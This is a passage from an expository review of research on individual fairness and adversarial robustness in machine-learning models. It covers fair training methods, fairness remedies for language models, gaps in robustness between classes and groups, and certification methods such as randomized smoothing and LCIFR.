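Yurochkin and Sun compared SenSeI with SenSR and with the pairing method of Garg and colleagues on classifying toxic comments. Each training run used 25 identity terms from a list of 50. The test then put each of the 50 terms into a comment and counted the comment as consistent only if the decision never changed. With ordinary training, 62.1% of comments were consistent, compared with 72.9% for SenSR, 76.3% for Garg and colleagues' method and 77.3% for SenSeI. All three fairness methods lowered balanced accuracy by between one and two points. Yurochkin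 and Sun conclude that SenSeI outperformed Garg and colleagues' method, but its one-point lead is much smaller than the spread of four to five points across repetitions. Its 4.4-point lead over SenSR is about the size of that spread.

In a second task, the model had to identify people's occupations from 400,000 short biographies, and the test swapped male and female pronouns. With SenSeI, consistency under this swap rose from 94.2% to 97.7%, and balanced accuracy did not fall (84.2% before and 84.3% after). Gender seems to have been a misleading clue in this task.

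On the Adult data, SenSeI with a heavy fairness weight raised agreement between predictions for husband and wife to 94.5%, slightly above SenSR. But its balanced accuracy fell to 76.8%, and its agreement across gender and race was 96.3%, lower than SenSR's. So neither method is better overall. SenSeI's main advantage is that the trainer can choose how much accuracy to give up.

### Training against both kinds of change

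SenSR and SenSeI ignore differences along sensitive directions, but these directions don't capture what else about a person would have been different in another group. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) uses a causal metric that puts a person at distance zero from their counterfactual twins. Its method, CDRO, trains on the worst case jointly over the twins and small changes in the other features. This makes it the most direct attempt here to obtain fairness and ordinary robustness from one objective.

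For linear causal equations and a linear score, with several common loss functions, they prove that no search over small changes is necessary. The worst-case loss equals

(average over people of the largest loss among their twins) + δ × (steepness),

where δ is the budget and steepness measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in the noise terms of the non-sensitive features. The first part deals with the sensitive attribute and the second with small changes.

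Steepness accounts for the causal effects of changing one feature on others. In one of the paper's examples, each unit of education adds two units of income. Suppose a score is 0.1 × education + 0.2 × income. If education rises by one unit, income rises by two, and the score rises by 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Ordinary adversarial training changes education and income separately, so it would count only a 0.1 increase in the score for the same rise in education.

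They tested CDRO with logistic regression on three datasets: Adult, COMPAS and a synthetic one whose causal equations they wrote themselves. Sex was the sensitive attribute in the two real datasets. The true causal equations for these datasets are unknown, so they took causal graphs from earlier work and fitted linear equations to the data. They repeated every run with 100 random seeds and compared CDRO with ordinary training, adversarial training without causal information, and ROSS, which adds a reward if a small change to a person's record could lead to a favourable decision.

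In the table below, "unfair" is the share of people for whom somebody within the given causal distance gets the opposite decision. "Twin differs" is the share whose twin gets the opposite decision. "Fragile" is the share whose decision can be reversed by a change of the given size that leaves the sensitive attribute the same. All figures are percentages.

| Data | Training | Accuracy | Unfair at 0.05 | Unfair at 0.01 | Twin differs | Fragile at 0.05 | Fragile at 0.01 |
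|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary | 79 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Adult | Adversarial | 79 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Adult | ROSS | 78 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Adult | CDRO | 73 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 68 | 26 | 23 | 22 | 4 | 1 |
| COMPAS | Adversarial | 67 | 20 | 17 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| COMPAS | ROSS | 67 | 33 | 30 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| COMPAS | CDRO | 66 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
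| Synthetic | Ordinary | 69 | 40 | 39 | 38 | 15 | 13 |
| Synthetic | Adversarial | 67 | 20 | 19 | 19 | 11 | 10 |
| Synthetic | ROSS | 69 | 44 | 43 | 43 | 18 | 17 |
| Synthetic | CDRO | 66 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Of the real datasets, COMPAS gives the strongest support for the method. The share of defendants whose twin would get a different decision fell from 22% to 1%, while accuracy fell by two points. Adversarial training without the causal metric reduced that share only to 16%.

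The results on the Adult dataset are much less encouraging. The ordinarily trained model already treated few people unfairly, so there was little to gain, and accuracy fell from 79% to 73%. If the processed data kept the original proportions, a model that predicts everyone earns less than $50,000 would be right about 76% of the time and would be perfectly fair and robust. Ehyaei and colleagues still describe the loss of accuracy as slight.

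Ordinary robustness improved clearly only on the synthetic data, where fragility at the larger radius fell from 15% to 2%. It stayed at 4% on COMPAS and rose from 3% to 4% on Adult, which is within the spread across runs. Ehyaei and colleagues suspect that linear equations fit Adult badly. Ordinary training on the real datasets also left little fragility to remove, so these runs are a weak test of whether one objective can produce both fairness and robustness.

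The fairness figures for the real data have a further limit. The same equations defined the twins in training and in the test, so the figures show that CDRO achieves fairness under a given causal model but do not test whether that model is correct.

### Language models

A language model answers in free text, so there is no single score to compare. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, studied what happens when developers train a language model to be helpful. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in gender (female or male) or race (Black or white), and had a language model label each pair under a policy written with domain experts. The difference should not affect the answer in 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, but should affect it in 379, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers.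 Either approach is acceptable in the rest.

The experiment started from a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on conversations with no mention of people. This model treated the two versions of a prompt alike but was not very helpful. The experiment then applied a standard form of reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. The model became more helpful, but its answers to the two versions grew less alike.

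The reward model is part of the cause. In 69.0% of the comparisons by race, it scored the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a white person, and in 73.8% of those by gender, it did so when the prompt mentioned a man. A constant bonus of this kind does no harm in training, because the method only compares answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also added about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender when it scored an answer under the prompt that had produced it. This does affect training, because it favours answers tailored to the group.

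Demir and colleagues tried four remedies. The most direct penalises differences between the next-word probabilities under the two prompts, much as SenSeI penalises differences between outputs. It did well on tests with a fixed set of answers but poorly on free text, where the two answers began alike and then diverged. It also penalises harmless differences, such as "she" for "he".

The other three compare rewards. One averages the rewards an answer gets under the two prompts. This can favour the wrong answer, because one that scores 10 and 2 has a higher average than one that scores 5 and 5. Another pushes the average rewards for the two prompts together, but a reward of 5 under one prompt may not mean the same as a reward of 5 under the other. The most successful method avoids this problem. It takes the answers to the male prompt, changes the gendered words, and scores them under the female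 prompt alongside the answers the model wrote for that prompt. It then does the same in the other direction.

This method scored highest with three language models that judged substance, tone, assumed ability and unwanted remarks about identity, and it kept most of the gain in helpfulness. The remedies slowed the growth of bias, but none stopped it, and the trained models were still less even-handed than the original model. The results cover one small model and two attributes, so they do not show how large the effect is in commercial systems.

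Another approach changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, instead of its training. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied language models that screen job candidates. Instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompts contained realistic details, and the models then favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The researchers found the directions in the activations that correlate with race and gender and neutralised them while the model was running. Bias fell below 2.5% in every case, and usually below 1%, with performance largely intact. This resembles deleting sensitive directions from the input, as in the names experiment, but it happens inside the network.

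Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, tried a similar technique on TabPFN v2, a transformer that makes predictions from tables. They ran it on pairs of records for the same person with different values for race, and used the difference between the activations in one layer as a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector during later runs is meant to cancel the effect of race. They learned vectors from COMPAS and from data on urinary tract infections in children, and tried each vector on both datasets.

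For half of the vectors, the paired records differed only in race. For the other half, a language model had also changed any features it predicted race would affect. At the chosen strength, steering reduced the average effect of race on the predicted probability in seven of eight combinations. The vectors from pairs that differed only in race reduced the effect most, by 0.089 to 0.154, but lowered accuracy by up to 5.5 points. The others reduced the effect by 0.018 to 0.088 and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points.

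In the eighth combination, a vector learned from race flips in COMPAS *increased* the effect of race on COMPAS predictions by 0.165. Anderson and colleagues suspect this happened because the flips did not change other features that correlate with race. Their method for locating the effect also gave weak results, since disabling the layer they chose removed only 1.6% of it. Steering takes little compute, but these results are a good reason to measure its effect on each dataset before relying on it.

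### The accuracy cost

Fair training lowers accuracy if the labels depend on something the model may no longer use. Suppose two groups of equal size have identical finances, but in the records 60% of one group repaid and 40% of the other did. A model that uses group membership can predict repayment for the first group and default for the second and be right 60% of the time, while a model that treats everyone alike is right 50% of the time.

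Whether those ten points are a real loss depends on why the records differ. If members of the second group more often lost their jobs, the fair model makes more mistakes about who will repay. If the lender's staff more readily recorded that group's late payments as defaults, some of the lost accuracy came from reproducing the staff's bias. The experiments above measured accuracy against the recorded labels, so they cannot distinguish these two cases.

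Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak (2025), in *On the Correlation Between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models*, asked which people the conflict affects. They trained Bayesian networks, which represent probabilistic links between variables, on fourteen datasets without any fairness method. For each person, they calculated how far the predicted probability could move if the sensitive attributes changed. Predictions were less accurate for people whose predicted probability could move further.

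On eight of the fourteen datasets, the networks did not use the sensitive attributes, because these added nothing to the other features. A rule against using them directly would not reduce such a network's accuracy, although proxies could still influence its predictions. To test their hypothesis on these datasets too, Antonucci and colleagues forced the networks to link every feature to the outcome. The same pattern appeared, though less clearly where the predictions were already poor.

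Some of this correlation may come from how log-odds convert to probabilities. If changing a sensitive attribute adds 1 to the log-odds, a probability of 50% rises to 73%, but a probability of 95% rises only to 98%. Predictions near 50% are also most often wrong. So the people whose predictions depend most on a sensitive attribute may just be the borderline cases, and the correlation doesn't show that making a model fairer would make it more accurate.

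Antonucci and colleagues suggest using the standard model for people whose predictions hardly depend on sensitive attributes, and a fairer but perhaps less accurate model for everyone else. This would limit any loss of accuracy to the cases where the standard model is least reliable. But using two models could itself lead to similar people being treated differently. Suppose three applicants differ only in a sensitive attribute with three values, and the standard model gives them 20%, 50% and 80%. Changing the attribute can move the middle applicant's prediction by at most 30 points and the other two by up to 60. With a cut-off at 40 points, the standard model would be used for the middle applicant and the fairer model for the other two.

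## Experiments in which robustness and fairness come apart

SenSR, SenSeI and CDRO search for worst cases under a fair metric, while ordinary adversarial training searches an ℓp ball. In 2020, several research groups noticed that the protection from ordinary adversarial training can be very uneven.

### Unequal protection

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same image network on CIFAR10 with and without adversarial training. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Every CIFAR10 class has the same number of images, so a shortage of examples can't explain the differences below.

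| Class | Error, ordinary training | Error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The ordinary network misclassified every image under attack, so adversarial training raised accuracy under attack for all four classes, by 66 points for cars but 17 for cats. It also added far more errors on unaltered images for cats than for cars. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also found that adversarial training widened the gaps between classes.

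This can happen in a model with a single input x. Suppose x follows a bell curve around −2 with standard deviation 1 in one class (the tight class), and around 2 with standard deviation 2 in the other (the spread class). The classes are equally common, and the model assigns everything below a cut-off to the tight class. An attacker can move x by 0.5, which in effect moves the two centres to −1.5 and 1.5. Because the tight class is densely packed, the attack pushes more of its members over the cut-off. Training the model against the attack therefore moves the cut-off away from the tight class and into the spread one.

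| Cut-off chosen for | Position | Error, tight class | Error, spread class | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors without attack | −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| Fewest errors under attack | −0.08 | 2.8% | 14.9% | 14.6% |
| Equal errors | −0.67 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 17.1% |

Xu and colleagues proved that the best robust linear classifier shifts in this direction for two such classes with any number of features. The last row shows the opposite problem, which Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) analysed in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*. Equalising the error rates moves the cut-off into the dense part of the tight class. They proved that, under some conditions on the spread, this cut-off has the smallest average distance to the data of any cut-off between the two centres, so the model is easier to attack.

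Part of the gap between classes in real networks is avoidable. Xu and colleagues gave weak classes more weight in training and allowed larger adversarial changes to their training images. On CIFAR10, this reduced the worst class's error under attack from 82.7% to 69.5% but raised the average error on unaltered images from 15.5% to 17.0%. On a dataset of house numbers, both errors fell, from 73.7% to 64.0% for the worst class under attack and from 9.4% to 7.7% on average for unaltered images.

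Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, asked the same question about groups of people. They say a model has "robustness bias" if one group lies much closer to its decision boundary than the rest. This bias can't be detected from accuracy alone. In their toy example, two classifiers label every point correctly, but an attacker can flip the predictions for 70% of one subgroup and 30% of the other under the first classifier, and for 30% of each under the second.

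They estimated a person's distance from the boundary in a real network by looking for the smallest change that altered the prediction. They used two attack methods on five standard networks, for 151 classes or groups from five image datasets. The two methods agreed on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 708 of 755 comparisons. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs, the networks predicted people's age group. Photographs labelled "black" tended to be less robust than the others in every network, and those labelled "asian" more robust.

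### What the gaps imply for similar people

These early studies measured gaps between classes or groups, not individual fairness. A cat and a car are not similar when the task is to tell them apart, so the similarity condition does not require a network to be equally robust on both. A group of people may also lie closer to the decision boundary because more of its members are borderline cases.

Equal protection across groups doesn't establish individual fairness either. Model A decides entirely by group, yet both groups are equally far from its threshold if their incomes have the same symmetric distribution.

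Unequal protection can still lead to unequal treatment of similar people. Suppose one group's records capture only half of its members' income, and a lender corrects for this by doubling the recorded figure. Two applicants with the same true income, one from each group, both score 0.70. The approval threshold is 0.60, so the model rightly treats them alike. Now a clerk enters both recorded incomes 0.07 too low. The applicant whose income is fully recorded drops to 0.63 and is approved. The other drops to 0.56 and is refused, because the lender's correction also doubles the error.

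### Larger gaps with better protection

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) measures gaps in robustness between classes without running attacks. For each image, it subtracts the model's highest confidence in any wrong label from its confidence in the correct one, then multiplies the result by about 1.25. If the model misclassifies the image, the score is zero. The score is a lower bound on the ℓ2 change an attacker would need to alter the prediction. Averaging the scores within each class shows how protection differs between classes.

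Shah and colleagues applied the measure to 22 published robust models, 17 of them for CIFAR10. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of those 17 and "dog" in the other four. The difference between the strongest and weakest class ranged from 0.11 to 0.43, and models with higher average scores tended to have larger differences. They interpret this as a tension between robustness and fairness.

Their own detailed results cast doubt on that interpretation, and three of the models are enough to show why. In the last column, 0 means all classes have the same score.

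| Model | Average score | Strongest minus weakest class | Weakest class | Relative inequality (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu2020 | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.047 | 0.194 |
| Augustin2020 | 0.488 | 0.435 | 0.218 | 0.142 |
| Augustin_WRN_ext | 0.526 | 0.319 | 0.335 | 0.105 |

Wu2020 has the smallest gap of the 17 models, but even its best class scores 0.158, which is below the weakest class of Augustin2020. Measuring fairness by the weakest class or by relative inequality reverses the trade-off, and the model with the highest average is then also the fairest.

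The scores also depend on how confident a model is. Wu2020 and Augustin2020 do about equally well on a standard attack benchmark (73.7% and 72.9% correct), yet their average scores differ by a factor of more than four. If all of one model's scores are four times as large as another's, its gaps will be too. This difference in scale may explain some of the correlation between robustness and inequality.

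### Robustness within a fairness budget

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (November 2026), Rivas and Frank studied how to train for robustness and group fairness together. They used logistic regression and a small neural network to predict high incomes in the Adult data, without including the person's sex as an input. The attacker could change six numeric fields, such as age and working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

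They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a "budget", a cap on the squared difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. The table uses a budget of 0.015, which allows a difference of up to about 12 percentage points. "Gap" is the percentage-point difference between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income. All figures are averages over three runs.

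| Model | Training | Balanced accuracy | Same, under attack | Gap | Same, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% | 19.0 | 23.9 |
| Logistic | Adversarial | 74.0% | 71.9% | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Logistic | With budget | 69.1% | 67.3% | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| Network | Ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 | 24.2 |
| Network | Adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 | 18.9 |
| Network | With budget | 74.3% | 71.1% | 10.0 | 9.6 |

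Adversarial training removed 86% to 90% of the extra gap that the attack caused, but hardly changed the gap that existed without one. It made the existing distribution of predictions more stable. The budget halved the gap, and under attack these models were still more accurate than the ordinarily trained ones.

The budget also reversed a different gap, in how often the models correctly identified high-earning men and women. After adversarial training alone, logistic regression identified the men 17.3 percentage points more often. With the budget, it identified the women 3.0 points more often, mostly because the rate for men fell by 15.8 points, while the rate for women rose by 4.5. For the network, the gap went from 8.7 points in men's favour to 8.7 points in women's.

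Under attack at the tightest budget, 0.005, women were ahead by about 20 points in logistic regression and 22 in the network. Rivas and Frank could not locate the crossing point precisely because results near it varied by about five points between runs. They also did not test the budget without adversarial training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

They did not measure individual fairness. But because sex was not an input, every model in the table, including those with a gap of 19 points, gives the same prediction for two people who differ only in recorded sex. The husband-or-wife field, a proxy for sex, remained an input.

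### Treated alike and both wrong

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) test both properties on the same pairs of people in *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness*. Their criterion, robust individual fairness, covers a person, everyone who differs from that person only in sensitive attributes, and every rewording of their texts that keeps the meaning. All the resulting predictions must be within ε of the correct answer, so any two are at most 2ε apart. A model that meets the criterion is therefore both robust and fair within these limits.

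Their testing method, RIFair, starts with two texts that differ only in a sensitive attribute and replaces words with synonyms. A language model proposes the synonyms, and a second model keeps those that imply the original and are implied by it. The search then looks for one of three failures:

- The first person's prediction stays correct but the counterpart's is wrong ("robust biased").
- Both predictions are wrong in the same way ("unrobust fair").
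- The first person's prediction is wrong but the counterpart's is correct ("unrobust biased").

One pair that RIFair alters comes from the Adult data, with each record written out as a sentence. Both people are 28-year-old married women who left school after ninth grade and work 40 hours a week in protective services. One is Black and the other is American Indian. Both earn at most $50,000, which the classifier initially predicts correctly. RIFair then changes "9th" to "Grade 9", "Female" to "Lady" and "United-States" to "USA", along with a few other phrases. The classifier now predicts more than $50,000 for both women, so the pair still passes a fairness test that compares the two predictions.

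Other rewordings of the same pair affect the two women differently. With "Female Gender" in one text and "Lady" in the other, among other changes, the prediction for the Black woman stays correct, but the prediction for the other woman becomes wrong. Some of the substitutes are hardly English, such as "no capital gain manifestation" for a capital gain of zero, so a few of these failures may have little bearing on ordinary applications.

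Li and colleagues ran the search on four text classifiers, first with separate synonyms for each person and then with the same synonyms for both. The table shows the search's average success rate.

| Failure | Separate synonyms | Same synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Only the counterpart wrong | 18.0% | 7.9% |
| Only the first person wrong | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Both wrong | 24.7% | 22.0% |

More than half of the unequal predictions disappear when both texts use the same words, so many of them seem to reflect the classifier's sensitivity to wording rather than to race or gender. They still violate individual fairness if the fair metric treats synonyms as identical, and real applicants choose their own words.

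Tests of a single property missed many of these failures. When the search targeted errors in only the counterpart's prediction, the pass rate was 93.2% on the robustness measure and 75.1% on the joint measure, because the robustness measure covered only the first person's prediction. Running the same test on both people would have exposed the error. When the search targeted errors in both predictions, the pass rate was 93.9% on the fairness measure and 69.3% on the joint measure. The robustness measure detected these errors, with a pass rate of 71.3%, because it compares the prediction with the correct label.

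The two properties can also improve together. Li and colleagues retrained the classifiers on examples that RIFair had generated from 1,000 short biographies. Both predictions were then wrong 30.6% of the time, down from 42.9%, and the two kinds of unequal failure fell by about half. The test used the same kind of attack as the training, so it is unclear how much the retraining helps with other changes.

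### What causes the conflicts

Some of these conflicts exist only between metrics. As the 17 CIFAR10 models become more robust, they look less fair if fairness means a small absolute gap, but often fairer if it means a well-protected weakest class. Model A is another example, as is the group fairness method in the SenSR experiments that made predictions less consistent between husbands and wives. More data or a better training method won't settle such a conflict, because somebody has to decide which measure matters for the task.

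Others come from differences between populations. In the example with one input, the cut-offs differ because one class is more spread out. If both classes had the same spread, all three cut-offs would be at 0. A similar difference affects the fairness budget, because a smaller share of women than men in the Adult data have high incomes. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), a review, attributes uneven robustness to how features are distributed across groups, to some classes being harder, and to biases from pre-training. Nanda and colleagues found evidence that pre-training contributes. Networks pre-trained on other images already showed robustness bias after one pass through the face data, while a network trained from scratch showed almost none at that point.

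A conflict can also arise because the model is too simple. Suppose creditworthiness runs from 0 to 1, everyone who defaults is at 0.3 or below, and everyone who repays is at 0.6 or above. The lender's records understate creditworthiness by 0.2 for group 2. If the model uses a single cut-off, the safest one for group 1 is 0.45, which leaves a margin of 0.15 on each side. But this cut-off refuses members of group 2 whose true creditworthiness is between 0.60 and 0.65, while approving equally creditworthy members of group 1. A cut-off of 0.35 classifies everyone correctly but reduces the smallest margin to 0.05. Adding a second cut-off of 0.25 for group 2 gives everyone a margin of at least 0.15 and treats equally creditworthy people the same, but the model then has to use group membership, which the law may not allow.

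The fairness-budget experiment fits this explanation, though two small models are weak evidence. At similar gaps, the budget lowered accuracy under attack by 4.6 points for logistic regression and 3.1 points for the network.

Tran and colleagues describe their result as showing that fairness and robustness cannot both be achieved in their task. Their model is only a single cut-off, but a more flexible model would hardly help in the example with one input, because the conflict lies in the data. The most accurate rule of any kind would add a second cut-off at about −6.3, where almost nobody falls. To reduce the conflict, the model would need another feature that separates the two classes better.

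## Proofs that a trained model treats similar people alike

Counting unfair decisions in a test set can't rule out violations on inputs outside it. A form with ten fields and ten possible values in each allows ten billion applications, and a test covers a tiny part of them. A certificate is a proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. Robustness researchers developed several ways to obtain such proofs, and fairness researchers have adapted three of them. Some of these certificates cover every possible pair of people, while others cover one person and everyone similar to that person.

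### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019 as a defence against adversarial examples, works on any trained model. The lender adds random noise to an application many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and uses the share of approvals as the applicant's chance of a loan. This share changes gradually even where the model's answer changes abruptly. Yeom and Fredrikson matched the noise to the fair metric and obtained a guarantee that covers all possible pairs of applicants.

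Their theorem applies to models with two possible answers and to weighted ℓ2 metrics. The lender adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with mean zero and variance 1/(2πwᵢ) to each feature, where wᵢ is the feature's weight. Any two people's chances of approval then differ by at most d(x, x′), whatever the original model.

A model that looks only at income, on a scale from 0 to 1, might approve everyone at 0.60 or above. If income has weight 1, the noise has variance 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159 and a standard deviation of about 0.40. With this noise added, an applicant at 0.60 has a 50.0% chance of approval, and one at 0.70 has a 59.9% chance. Their chances differ by 0.099, slightly less than the 0.10 distance between them under the metric.

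The variance was chosen to produce this result. The gap between two applicants 0.10 apart equals the probability that the noise falls in a certain interval of width 0.10. A bell curve with this variance has a peak height of exactly 1, so no such interval can hold more than 0.10 of the probability. The general proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, to show that no model, however complicated, can produce a larger gap between two people at the same distance than a single step like this one.

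Smoothing also makes the model less decisive. The original model never approved an applicant with an income of 0 and always approved one with an income of 1, while the smoothed model approves them 6.6% and 84.2% of the time, respectively. Features with smaller weights need more noise. At a weight of 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of about 4, which obscures a feature that runs from 0 to 1. At a weight of zero, the formula would require infinite noise, so the lender would have to delete the feature instead.

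Nobody can average exactly over all possible noise, so Yeom and Fredrikson ran their models on 100,000 noisy copies of each record. For any given pair of people, the chances then differ by at most the pair's fair distance plus 0.01, except with a probability of at most 0.00018. For 1,000 applicants, who form 499,500 pairs, this bound allows about 90 exceptions on average.

They tested the method on four datasets, using networks with two layers of 128 neurons. Three were about people: Adult, COMPAS and the Strategic Subject List, which the Chicago police used to score people's risk of involvement in a shooting. On these, the unsmoothed network's accuracy was within 1.5 points of logistic regression's, so smoothing had little extra accuracy to preserve. The fourth dataset was for detecting epileptic seizures from 178 readings of brain activity. On it, the unsmoothed network was 96.6% accurate,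 against 82.2% for logistic regression, and Gaussian smoothing lowered the network's accuracy by at most 0.2 points under the ℓ1 and ℓ2 metrics.

The seizure result shows that smoothing need not eliminate a network's advantage, but the guarantee may be weak. The metric's weights averaged 1. If all 178 readings had that weight and differed by 0.1 between two records, the records would be 1.33 apart, and the guarantee doesn't limit the gap in probability at distances above 1. The accuracy figures were also computed after turning probabilities into labels, which breaks the guarantee because of the threshold problem.

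### The link to differential privacy

A computation on a database is differentially private if changing one person's record multiplies the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor. If the factor is close to 1, the result reveals little about that person. Dwork and colleagues' fairness condition generalises differential privacy. The two are the same when x and y are whole databases instead of people, the distance between them is a constant times the number of records in which they differ, and the distance between their output distributions is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio.

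Yeom and Fredrikson used this link for a second kind of smoothing, with Laplace noise. The density of the noise t is proportional to exp(−2 d(0, t)), so it falls off exponentially with fair distance. If two people are 0.10 apart, the triangle inequality implies that the density at any point changes by a factor of at most e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 when the noise is centred on one person instead of the other. The probability of each outcome therefore changes by at most the same factor, c. A result from the privacy literature limits the total variation distance to

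(c − 1)/(c + 1),

which is 0.0997 here and never exceeds the fair distance. This version works for every weighted ℓp metric and for any number of outcomes.

Laplace noise gives stronger protection than Gaussian noise to people with a small chance of approval. If an applicant has a 1% chance, someone 0.10 away can have at most a 1.22% chance under Laplace smoothing, but up to 1.9% under Gaussian smoothing.

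However, Laplace smoothing adds far more noise when there are many features. With 178 features of weight 1 and the ℓ2 metric, the average length of the noise is 89, compared with about 5.3 for Gaussian noise. With Laplace noise, the model mostly receives inputs that look nothing like the original record. In the experiments, Gaussian smoothing preserved more accuracy even under ℓ1 metrics, for which Laplace smoothing has a tighter theoretical guarantee.

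### Certifying one person at a time

Another approach is to translate the fair metric into ordinary distance and then use an existing robustness proof. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) divides this work among three parties. A regulator writes a logical rule for who counts as similar. A data producer trains an encoder, a network that turns each record into a list of numbers, so that similar people get nearly the same numbers. A data consumer, such as a lender, trains a classifier on those numbers.

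Under one of the rules, two people are similar if all their categorical fields except race match and no numerical field differs by more than a set amount. A rule can also set different limits for different cases. On the Adult data, one version allows an age difference of about 2.6 years if both people are under 37 and about 5.3 years if both are over 37. Another rule, for law students, compares each student's rank within their own racial group, so two students can be similar even if their grades differ a lot. Such rules are much easier to read and dispute than a learned embedding.

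The method, called LCIFR, produces a certificate for one person in two steps. The producer finds the smallest ℓ∞ ball around the person's numbers that contains the numbers of everyone similar to them. The consumer then proves that the classifier gives the same label everywhere in that ball, which is an ordinary robustness proof. The consumer doesn't need to know the similarity rule or see the original record.

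Suppose the encoder turns an applicant into the numbers 0.5 and 0.7, and nobody similar differs by more than 0.05 in either. The classifier approves anyone whose numbers add up to at least 1. This applicant's sum is 1.2 and a similar person's is at least 1.1, so everyone similar also gets the loan. If the radius were 0.12 instead of 0.05, the sum could fall to 0.96 and the proof would fail. The classifier might still approve everyone similar, because the region within that radius usually contains points that don't correspond to any similar person.

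Ruoss and colleagues tested a rule that ignored certain categorical fields, such as gender on Adult and race on COMPAS, and allowed each numerical field to differ by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The table gives percentages for LCIFR and for the same kind of model trained without the fairness term.

| Data | Certified people, without | Certified people, LCIFR | Balanced accuracy, without | Balanced accuracy, LCIFR |
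|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 47.5 | 97.6 | 74.7 | 70.8 |
| COMPAS | 30.9 | 75.6 | 64.9 | 62.5 |
| Crime | 6.2 | 63.3 | 84.4 | 81.7 |
| German | 68.0 | 95.5 | 69.2 | 49.8 |
| Health | 24.7 | 97.3 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| Law School | 11.6 | 28.9 | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The Health result is the best of these, since the certified share quadrupled with almost no loss of accuracy. On the German credit data, the balanced accuracy of 49.8% is no better than chance. Ordinary accuracy there was 70.0%, close to the 71.0% that a trivially fair model would get by always giving the more common answer, so the 95.5% certified share is not much of an achievement.

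One experiment shows that ordinary robustness training can produce fairness. On the Health data, a classifier with two hidden layers had certificates for 34% of people after normal training and 70.8% after adversarial training, while its accuracy fell by 1.6 points. A plain ℓ∞ ball was enough for the adversarial training because the encoder had already brought similar people close together in ℓ∞ distance.

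An LCIFR certificate covers only the person it was computed for and the people similar to that person. Computing one took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds on average, depending on the dataset, so a lender could do it for each applicant before deciding. The lender would still need a policy for applicants whose proof fails.

### Photographs

A rule about fields on a form doesn't work for photographs, because no single pixel records skin tone. In *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) therefore defined similarity with Glow, a generative model that converts an image into a list of numbers and can recover the exact image from them. They averaged the lists for faces labelled as having pale skin and those for the other faces, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference from a photograph's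 list makes the skin look paler or darker. Two photographs count as similar if a limited change of this kind turns one into the other.

Exact solvers cannot handle networks of this size, so both steps of the proof use smoothing. The first step finds a radius that contains the representations of all similar faces, and the second finds a radius within which the classifier's prediction stays the same. If the second radius is larger, then with high probability the classifier treats all these faces alike.

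The main task was to detect whether a person was smiling. With pale skin as the sensitive attribute, the share of certified photographs rose from 0.6% after ordinary training to 98.0%, while accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 85.9%. Simply adding artificially altered faces to the training data raised the share to 12.2%. On the harder task of assigning faces to one of nine age groups, with race as the sensitive attribute, the share rose from zero to 65.9% and accuracy fell from 42.2% to 41.5%.

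These shares don't measure the proportion of people a model treats fairly. The ordinary smile detector had certificates for 0.6% of photographs, but changing the skin tone in a photograph where the proof failed might not change the answer.

The result also depends heavily on how the direction is chosen. Peychev and colleagues tried a second direction, perpendicular to the boundary of a linear classifier that detects pale skin. After ordinary training, 34.0% of photographs had certificates with this direction, compared with 0.6% with the first. Ordinary training uses neither direction, so only the definition of a similar face had changed. Peychev and colleagues also acknowledge that a person may see two faces as similar even though the generative model does not connect them, so a certificate may not hold for real faces.

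### Proofs about every pair

Benussi and colleagues look for the largest gap in scores between any two similar people:

δmax = max |f(x′) − f(x″)| over all x′ and x″ with d(x′, x″) ≤ ε.

If δmax is at most δ, the network is ε-δ fair for everyone.

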